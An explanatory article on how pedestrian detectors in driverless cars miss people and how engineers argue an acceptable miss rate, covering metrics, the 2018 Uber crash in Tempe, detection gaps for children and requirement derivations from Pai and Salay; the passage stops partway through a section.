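# Pedestrian detection that must not fail: how a perception system can be argued safe without exhaustive testing

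## What does it mean for a machine to miss a pedestrian?

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people in a vehicle's sensor data early enough for the vehicle to slow down or stop. Driver assistance software backs up a human who is also watching the road, but in a driverless car nobody else is watching, so the car may hit a person the software misses. Current systems mostly use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets from example pictures.

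### From the lens to the brakes

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a person stepping onto a crossing as a car approaches at 60 km/h. A camera above the car's rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second, each 1280 pixels wide and 960 high. The system can lose the pedestrian at any processing step between the camera and the brakes, a sequence that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) summarises as "see, think, act".

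The first place a system can miss a pedestrian is the sensor. A person behind a parked van doesn't appear in the camera image, and a person in heavy rain or against a low sun may barely be visible. Many vehicles add radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, but both sensors also have blind spots.

The detector network then takes the image and returns a list of detections. Each detection has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the network produces no box for the person, the later steps have no detection of that person to use.

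Networks often produce several boxes for the same person, so many systems run a clean-up step that keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. When two people walk shoulder to shoulder, this step can delete a real person as a duplicate. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a popular family of detectors, describes this failure and notes that some of the newest versions work without the step. Those versions still have trouble detecting a person who is mostly hidden behind someone else.

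The software next discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold, because low-scoring boxes often surround things that are not people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities containing 194,909 pedestrians. The best detector missed 1.2% of the pedestrians with the threshold at zero, which keeps every box, and 10.8% with the threshold at 0.75. Most of the pedestrians missed at 0.75 had a box that the threshold removed.

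The tracker links boxes from one image to the next into a track, a record of one object's position and motion over time. This step could recover some people whose low-scoring boxes would otherwise be discarded. *ByteTrack* (2021) introduced a method that first matches high-scoring boxes to existing tracks, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks, because a low score often belongs to a real person who is partly hidden. According to *ByteTraX* (2026), it is among the most widely used tracking methods. It helps detect a person who was in plain view a moment ago, but is much less useful for someone who has been half hidden from the start, because trackers commonly require a higher score to start a track than to continue one, as the survey *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (2026) explains.

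To avoid braking for a brief false detection, trackers also commonly wait to confirm an object until they have detected it in M of the last N images. The highway tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) reports an object only once its track is half a second old and has five detections. A car at 60 km/h covers more than eight metres in that half second. The tracker also deletes an unconfirmed track after 0.2 seconds without a new detection, so the wait may start again if detections are intermittent. A similar delay occurred in the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025). When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for a moment and came back, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late, sometimes too late to avoid a collision. A pedestrian's track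 can break in the same way.

The planner uses the confirmed tracks to choose what the car does. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that anyone within one metre of the crossing intends to cross and that anyone farther away does not, so they require the detector to place each person to within 50 centimetres. If the system detects a person but misplaces them by two metres, the planner can respond as if the system had never detected them.

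Braking is the last step, and it sets a deadline for detection. Gauerhof and colleagues put this deadline at 50 metres before the crossing for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. At their assumed deceleration of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in about 25 metres, which seems to leave roughly a second and a half at full speed for all the steps before braking. A later detection may still allow an emergency stop, but if it comes too late for that, braking can only reduce the speed of the collision.

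Some vehicles don't split these steps into separate pieces of software. Gammelli and colleagues describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which one learned model maps sensor data more or less directly to driving actions. Such a model can still miss a pedestrian, but there may be no list of boxes where an engineer could see that the person is missing.

### Counting hits and misses

Counting misses requires knowing where the people really were. Human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian in a set of images, and a program compares those boxes with the detector's. Two boxes almost never coincide to the pixel, so the program measures their overlap as intersection over union (IoU):

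$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. A detection usually counts as a hit if its IoU with the annotator's box is about 0.5 or more. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels out of a total of 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, which is a hit. If the detector's box is another 5 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.45, and the program records both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

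A real pedestrian with no matching box is a *false negative*, or miss. A reported pedestrian who is not there is a *false positive*, or false alarm. The *miss rate* is the share of real pedestrians whom the detector misses:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

*Recall* is one minus the miss rate. A detector that finds 190 of 200 pedestrians has a miss rate of 5% and a recall of 95%, regardless of how many false alarms it raises.

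These conventions match the danger only loosely. The box with an IoU of 0.45 failed the overlap test but would probably have stopped the car. Another box could pass the test while the system overestimates the person's distance, which is the more dangerous mistake. The count also gives everyone equal weight. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, object that a missed person in a distant crowd matters less than one in front of the bumper. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 metres for an emergency stop, including 0.4 seconds of processing, and treated clearly visible people within that range as the foreground. CityPersons, a standard validation set, had 348 such people and 1,269 clearly visible ones farther off, so an overall miss rate on it mostly reflects the distant ones. The foreground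 was easier, but even at a threshold of 0.01, which keeps nearly every box, seven of the 44 detectors they trained missed somebody there.

### One image or the whole approach

All of these rates concern single images. A *frame miss* is a miss in one camera image or one sensor scan. An *encounter miss* is a failure, over the vehicle's whole approach, to detect a pedestrian in time to brake. A system can miss a pedestrian in many frames and still detect them in time, and a low rate of frame misses does not rule out an encounter miss.

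Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h must detect a child by the time it is 22 metres away, and the child comes out from behind a van when the car is 32 metres away. The car covers those ten metres in 1.2 seconds, which gives a detector 36 frames at 30 frames a second. Detector A misses the child in every third frame, but a tracker that requires three hits in five frames still confirms the child almost at once, and the car stops. Over ten such approaches, A has a frame miss rate of 33% and no encounter misses. Detector B finds the child in all 36 frames on nine approaches and in none on the tenth, perhaps because that child is crouching. Its frame miss rate is only 10%, but it fails to detect one child in ten.

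Long runs of missed frames are a realistic worry, because consecutive images look alike and whatever hides a person in one tends to hide them in the next. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, therefore treat long gaps in detection as a somewhat greater concern than scattered misses, and note that standard accuracy scores don't distinguish between the two. Gauerhof and colleagues tried to write this difference into a requirement that the detector miss no object in more than one frame in five, since the next component disregards changes that last only one frame. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, define hazardous patterns over a whole drive, such as misses within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of the frames. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), which covers robots that must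 stop near people, recommends counting missed dangerous events as well as missed frames.

### No written definition of a pedestrian

Programmers of ordinary safety software start from a specification, which states what the program must do for every permitted input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Parts of such a specification are easy to write. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, offers the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. This rule removes some false alarms but doesn't help the system find pedestrians.

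Engineers therefore train the detector on examples. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in many thousands of images. The network predicts boxes and classes for each image, and a formula called the loss measures how far these differ from the human ones. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards, engineers run the network on labelled images kept out of training and count hits and misses as above.

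The examples thus stand in for the specification, but poorly, because they include only the cases somebody happened to photograph, not the possibly infinite number that a specification covers. Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public dataset, JAAD, against the requirements for their British crossing and found no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella. Most people in it were much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which the car has to decide. Labelling mistakes matter too, because a pedestrian the annotator missed becomes an example of something to ignore.

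Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed people standing with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often, on average, than people with legs apart or bent. They missed people seen from the side, as most people crossing a road are, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. No engineer wrote rules to produce these gaps, and rarity in the data can't fully explain them, because the detectors also did worse on straight elbows, which were three times as common as bent ones in the test images. The researchers found more direct evidence of the data's influence when they trained one general-purpose network further on pedestrian images without changing its architecture. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap for leg position fell from 12.6 points to 6.8, while the gap between side and front views grew from 4.7 to 7.2.

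Engineers can write down a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which it is designed to function. Gauerhof and colleagues chose British roads in daylight and variable weather; outside those conditions, the car must hand over to a driver or fall back to a safe mode. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a pedestrian detector, it has to connect miss counts on test images to a claim about crashes. Salay and colleagues found that earlier proposals lacked this connection.

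### Too many images to check

Testing every possible input would settle the matter without any specification of a pedestrian beyond a human judge's verdict on each image. The arithmetic rules it out. A 1280 by 960 colour image has three channels (red, green and blue) per pixel, and each channel takes one of 256 levels. The number of possible images is

$$256^{1280 \times 960 \times 3} = 256^{3{,}686{,}400},$$

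which has 8,877,736 digits. Even the 784-pixel grey pictures of handwritten numerals that researchers use as a toy problem allow $256^{784}$ possibilities, a number of 1,889 digits.

Nearly all of those images are meaningless speckle that no camera on a road would ever record, but the images that a camera could record are still far too many to test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites $10^{400}$ as a very conservative lower bound on the number of 1200 by 1200 images that a camera could capture. A machine that had checked a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{27}$. Restricting the operational design domain to dry roads at noon removes a great many images but still leaves far too many to check.

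An encounter miss depends on a sequence of images, which has far more possible values than a single image. The number of possible one-second videos from the same camera has 266 million digits. The sequence also depends on what the car does. If it brakes or swerves, every later image changes, so a recording from another drive no longer shows what the camera would have seen.

Any test therefore covers a tiny fraction of the situations the detector could encounter, and the pedestrians it will miss may be in the untested ones. The problem is to work out what we can justifiably claim about those misses from the situations we can test.

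## Why not simply demand zero misses?

A program that draws a pedestrian box at every position and size in every image has a miss rate of zero, because one of its boxes fits each real person. But a car that braked for all those boxes would never move, so a limit on misses is useful only with a limit on false alarms.

### What a lower threshold costs

The confidence threshold sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a detector processes ten images that contain five pedestrians. It returns eight boxes, but none around the fifth pedestrian.

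| What the box surrounds | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the crossing | 0.95 | hit | hit |
| Adult on the pavement | 0.88 | hit | hit |
| Person on a poster | 0.71 | false alarm | false alarm |
| Adult with an umbrella | 0.62 | hit | hit |
| Tree trunk | 0.44 | discarded | false alarm |
| Child beside a parked car | 0.35 | miss | hit |
| Shop mannequin | 0.22 | discarded | false alarm |
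| Postbox | 0.15 | discarded | false alarm |
| No box (person crouching behind a bin) | none | miss | miss |
| Miss rate | | 2 of 5 = 40% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| False alarms per image | | 1 in 10 = 0.1 | 4 in 10 = 0.4 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 recovers the child and quadruples the false alarms. No threshold recovers the person behind the bin.

Raising the threshold increases the miss rate much more for some detectors than for others. When the threshold was raised from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate of the best detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested rose by less than 10 percentage points, while that of YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose network, rose from 5.9% to 62.0%. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean the same thing in both networks, so a regulator couldn't make detectors comparable by prescribing one threshold for all.

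Researchers instead repeat the count at many thresholds and plot the miss rate against the number of false alarms per image. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and a better detector has a lower curve. To rank detectors by a single number, they commonly use the *log-average miss rate*. They read the miss rate at nine points on the curve, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image, and take the geometric mean:

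$$\text{log-average miss rate} = (m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_9)^{1/9} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \ln m_i\right)$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_9$ are the nine miss rates. Because the mean is geometric, halving the miss rate from 40% to 20% at one point improves the score as much as halving it from 2% to 1% at another.

A car, however, runs at one threshold, and the average may not show how well the detector performs at that threshold. Even the strictest of the nine points, 0.01 false alarms per image, means about one false alarm every three seconds at 30 images a second, which is high for road use. A tracker would remove false alarms that appear in only one image, but probably not one caused by a poster that stays in view.

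Feifel and colleagues set each of their 44 detectors to the threshold at which it missed the fewest foreground pedestrians, the clearly visible people within emergency-stopping range. Thirty-seven reached zero misses. The researchers then counted "ghost detections", false alarms that don't coincide with any real person. At these thresholds, the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image, or about 14 a second from a camera taking 30 images a second. Its design had the worst average score on the standard benchmark.

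### Why false alarms are dangerous

A car that brakes hard when no pedestrian is there can cause a collision behind it. At 45 mph, a driver following one second behind is about 20 metres back and, if both cars brake equally hard, has one second to react before a crash becomes unavoidable. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may also get tired of needless braking and switch the system off, which removes its protection for real pedestrians.

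Some false alarms matter less than others. Feifel and colleagues argue that a second box around a person already detected, or a stray box in a crowd, disturbs the driving much less than a box on an empty stretch of road.

Engineers can limit needless braking at any step between the camera and the brakes. They can raise the detection threshold, make the tracker wait for more detections, or delay the braking itself. Uber chose a delay for its test cars, and it was active when one of them killed a pedestrian.

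### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, was approaching at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what happened next and published the result as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

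| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
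| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which mattered because it used the label to predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old label.

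The software had detected an emergency by 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the investigators it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres.

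When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres away when the delay began. Stopping from 43 mph takes about 27 metres at Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s². The Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking would probably have made the collision much slower, and might have prevented it.

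The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. The agency listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber's worry about needless braking was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB didn't say how many of those followed needless braking. But Uber had reduced one risk by relying on a human operator to cover another, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

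The crash also shows that counting detections can be misleading. The radar picked up the woman more than 100 metres away, and the system kept tracking something at her position until the impact. It was still an encounter miss, because the system never reported a pedestrian in time to brake.

Uber removed the delay afterwards. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so the report doesn't show that the cars could have operated without the delay at 45 mph.

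### How good are detectors now?

Most papers on pedestrian detectors report a log-average miss rate on CityPersons, a set of European street images. The headline figure usually covers the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of the body visible. Feifel and colleagues listed ten detectors from 2018 to 2022, and their miss rates on this subset ranged from 8.7% to 11.0%. F2DNet had the lowest rate on this subset and also for heavily occluded people, those with less than 65% of the body visible, where its miss rate was 32.6%.

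Progress on this benchmark has been slow since then. *STG* (2026), which introduced a detector for partly hidden people, reports 32.05% under heavy occlusion. On the reasonable subset, the best January 2026 entry in *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons Reasonable*, Wizwand's online list of published scores, is about 9.2%, slightly worse than F2DNet's 2022 result. The list may be incomplete. All these figures are for research detectors working from single images, not the multi-sensor systems in commercial driverless cars.

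*STG* also illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. On a second benchmark, CrowdHuman, it had the lowest miss rate of the methods compared, 44.2%, but scored slightly below some rivals on average precision, which also penalises false alarms. The paper attributes the lower score to its method of filling in hidden body parts, which can make background clutter look more like a person.

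Occlusion raises the miss rate at short range too. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of the largely occluded pedestrians in KITTI, another driving dataset, and 3% of the fully visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres from the camera on average, well inside the 22 metres that Feifel and colleagues allow for an emergency stop. Occlusion raises the miss rate most when it hides the hips, knees and ankles, as when a person stands behind a parked car. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.25, hiding one of these joints raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose.

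Feifel and colleagues object that the reasonable subset can leave out people a car is about to hit. Annotators draw one box around the whole person and another around the visible part. The benchmark decides whom to include using only the height of the whole-person box and the ratio between the two boxes. In one example, these criteria exclude the person standing directly in front of the car, so a detector is not penalised for missing them, while people on a distant pavement are still scored.

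The researchers replaced the boxes with pixel-by-pixel outlines of each person and scored foreground pedestrians separately. The design that came second of four on the reasonable subset came last on foreground pedestrians when only ghosts counted as false alarms. A company that picked its detector by the headline figure could therefore pick one that does worse on the people nearest the car.

### Who do the systems miss most?

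Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested complete braking systems at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), they drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at a crosswalk. They varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux and 20 lux) and the mannequin's clothing (black, white, a reflective running jacket, and black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints).

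The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. When the mannequin wore the reflective strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down, whatever the lighting. The strips outline the moving joints, which helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape.

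More light helped only in some test conditions. With the mannequin in black and the headlights on low beam, the Mazda slowed by 30% on an unlit road and by 84% on a road lit to 20 lux. With the mannequin in white, the lighting made little difference.

Three cars are too few to describe the whole market, and road workers usually wear their strips on fluorescent fabric, which the study didn't test. Still, the Subaru's result shows that a car already on sale could avoid nearly all of these collisions.

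Other evidence suggests that these systems perform poorly in the dark, though manufacturers are improving them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that automatic emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research found no benefit on unlit roads at night. In tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. AAA also tested high-visibility clothing, and the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

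Detectors also miss children far more often than adults. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported this, and Li, Sarro and colleagues confirmed it in a larger study of newer networks, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). They ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images and had two people label each clearly visible pedestrian as a child or an adult. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. The more accurate detectors also had a gap. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

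The images contained only 591 children, but the difference in miss rates between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest size as a reason, since children fill fewer pixels and detectors miss small figures more often. The gap still matters for safety, because a child appears smaller than an adult at any given distance, including the distance at which the car has to brake.

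The evidence on skin tone is much less settled. Li and colleagues first reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In the revised version, later published as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average miss rates did not differ significantly, at 29.7% for dark-skinned people and 30.2% for light-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. All the skin-tone labels came from one dataset with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

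*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), by contrast, reports that a detector found people with lighter skin more reliably in a test with 1,000 images for each skin tone, although its confidence scores didn't differ significantly. On present evidence, the disadvantage for children is large and consistent, while any effect of skin tone seems to depend on the detector and the images.

### Two meanings of zero tolerance

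If "zero tolerance" means a measured miss rate of zero, no useful detector can meet it across all the people it will encounter. In Feifel and colleagues' test set, 37 detectors missed none of the 348 foreground pedestrians, but a perfect result on one set of that size is weak evidence that they would detect the next pedestrian. A company ordered to report zero misses could also easily comply by lowering the detection threshold until the car brakes constantly, or by choosing a test set with few hard cases.

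Zero tolerance can instead be a rule about conduct, under which a company must investigate every miss it finds and leave no known cause in place. If engineers can't correct the cause, the company must narrow the operational design domain so that the situation doesn't arise, or take the cars off the road. Companies can follow this rule, and it would have applied to Uber before the crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves. Uber trained operators for such encounters, but its software wasn't designed to account for those pedestrians. After the crash killed a woman, Uber made the necessary changes within nine months and resumed testing on a one-mile loop.

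Most pedestrians the system misses walk away unharmed, so to follow the rule, the company has to search its recordings for misses as well as review crashes. It also has to test again after each correction, because retraining can close one gap and widen another, as it did for leg position and side views in the experiment by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. The rule can't remove causes that nobody has found yet, so a company or regulator still has to set an acceptable rate of misses from those causes, and that rate has to be greater than zero.

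## How rarely must the detector miss for the vehicle to be safe?

Safety engineers find an acceptable miss rate by working down from what the vehicle must do to what each component must do. For a detector, the result should be a number they can check on test images.

### From stopping at a crossing to one miss in five frames

Gauerhof and colleagues start with the rule that the vehicle must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their 50-metre deadline follows from this rule and allows for a comfortable stop on a damp road. The detector may be uncertain about a person farther out, but at 50 metres it must report everyone on or close to the crossing, in the right position.

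Their limit of one missed frame in five also allows for the on-board computer, which may be too slow to identify every object in every frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies brief dropouts, in which a detector finds an object, loses it for one frame and finds it again. At 60 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car travels just over a metre between the two detections, which matters little at a range of 50 metres.

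The researchers judge their 50-centimetre limit on position errors to be sufficient, but they don't calculate it. The limit also affects how the training data is labelled. Each box must contain the whole person, because a box that cuts off an arm could make a detector seem accurate to 50 centimetres when it isn't. The box may be at most 10% larger than necessary, since oversized boxes would mark free road as occupied.

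None of these requirements includes a probability, although no detector will meet them every time. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 20% of frames on average, as the rule might seem to allow, would miss two or more frames in 26% of five-frame stretches. Under the same assumption, a detector could miss only about 0.3% of frames if it were to break the rule in just one stretch in 10,000.

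Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't test the rule because they had no processing pipeline, but they measured their detector's log-average miss rate. It was 29% for people more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall. These averages don't show how the misses were spread over consecutive frames, but they suggest that the detector was far from reaching 0.3%.

### From a failure target to a miss rate per image

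*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, derives how often a sign detector may fail in a braking aid for aircraft taxiing at an airport. The aid uses a camera to detect no-entry signs and warns the pilots when the aircraft approaches one. The pilots should see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the aid as minor, which in aviation allows one failure per 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts and allows the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. A flight passes two such signs on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

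The number of images the detector gets depends on how long it has before the pilot must start to react. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and brakes at up to 6 m/s². The detector must work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react and about 20 more while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai uses 12 images, a figure from an earlier assessment of the system. That number would fit a detector that processes ten images a second.

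The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails to confirm a real sign when the detector misses it in 7 or more. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Here $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are misses. For a miss rate of 10%, exactly seven misses have a probability of

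$$792 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.0000468,$$

and eight or more misses add 0.0000034. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. The target would still hold at a miss rate of 12.4%, but Pai requires 10% to leave a margin. On these assumptions, a detector that misses one image in ten gives a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The result depends heavily on how many hits the software needs to confirm a sign. If it needed five, the detector could miss about 17% of images and still meet the target, but with seven it could miss only about 8%. Requiring fewer hits would also make the software confirm more signs that aren't there. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

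Engineers can only estimate the true miss rate from test images. To find out how many they need, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a rate measured on $n$ independent samples is far from the true rate:

$$P(|\text{measured rate} - \text{true rate}| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

He sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Solving for $n$ gives

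$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2 \times 0.012^2} \approx 26{,}393.$$

The inequality holds for any distribution of the data, as long as the images are independent. Because it is so general, it requires more images than a method designed for counting misses would.

### When frames fail together

Successive frames from one approach are not independent. Pai's network uses only the current image and always gives the same output for the same image, so it will probably repeat a miss when the next image is nearly identical.

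Long runs of misses occur in recorded driving data. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector using both lidar and camera went about 16 seconds without a matching detection for a car almost straight ahead.

Suppose the sign detector misses one of every ten signs in all 12 of its images and finds the other nine in all 12 of theirs. Its miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system now misses 10% of signs, which is about 2,000 times the calculated rate and 500 times the target.

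A much smaller group of undetectable signs is enough to break the target. Let $s$ be the share of signs that the detector misses in every image, and suppose it misses the others independently in 10% of images. Then

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = s + (1-s) \times 0.00005$$

To stay within 2 in 10,000, $s$ must be below 0.00015, or about one sign in 6,700. If the detector never finds one sign in 1,000, the system misses about five times as many signs as the target allows, but the detector's miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%.

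Pai acknowledges that the frames are correlated, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements. In his view, engineers may not assume it when they verify the finished system, which they must test on realistic, correlated image sequences. He also argues that random misses lie between perfect detection and constant failure, and that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction".

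The reply is only partly convincing. The rule about verification is sound, and Pai keeps the original target of 2 in 10,000 on his list of requirements, so a large enough test on whole approaches would expose a detector that fails on every image of one sign in ten. But that detector meets the 10% limit per image while missing 500 times as many signs as the target allows. The limit therefore guarantees the target only if misses are independent. Random misses are better than constant failure, but assuming them isn't cautious, because a real detector's misses can be more clustered.

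Another of Pai's requirements limits misses within an approach to 18.7% of images, or at most two out of 12. This would reject the detector that never detects some signs. But if applied to every approach, it would also reject a detector whose misses are independent, because such a detector misses in three or more images in about 11% of approaches.

The correlation also reduces the effective sample size. If engineers collected the 26,393 images as complete approaches of 12 images each, they would have only about 2,200 approaches. A system exactly at the target would fail in fewer than one of them on average, so the test could not confirm the target without far more data.

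Salay and colleagues make the same assumption in a road example, where a lidar detector must find a stopped car ahead. They calculate that the approach lasts at most 55 frames and that a crash requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 of them. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The crowded rate rose more because they had only 67 crowded test frames.

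If misses are independent, the binomial formula then gives a dangerous sequence in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but account for 89% of this figure, so collecting more crowded test frames might lower the calculated risk more than improving the detector would.

Salay and colleagues concede that independence fails for unusual cars, where a miss in one frame probably means a miss in all of them. They propose a separate formula for such cars. Engineers could do the same for pedestrians, for example by treating crouching people as a group that the detector may miss in every frame. This would help only with groups that somebody has thought of and can count.

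Trackers can also allow for persistent misses. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) compares two ways of estimating the probability that an object still exists after three consecutive misses. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.11 and the tracker may drop the object. If it treats them as likely to persist, the estimate is 0.875. As with ByteTrack, this helps only once the detector has found the pedestrian.

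### How long must a miss last to cause a collision?

Salay and colleagues derived their figure of 14 frames from the car's braking. Their car travels at up to 40 km/h and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten lidar scans a second. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and the approaching car accelerates throughout. The tracker keeps an object for nine missed frames before losing it, which brings the total to 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

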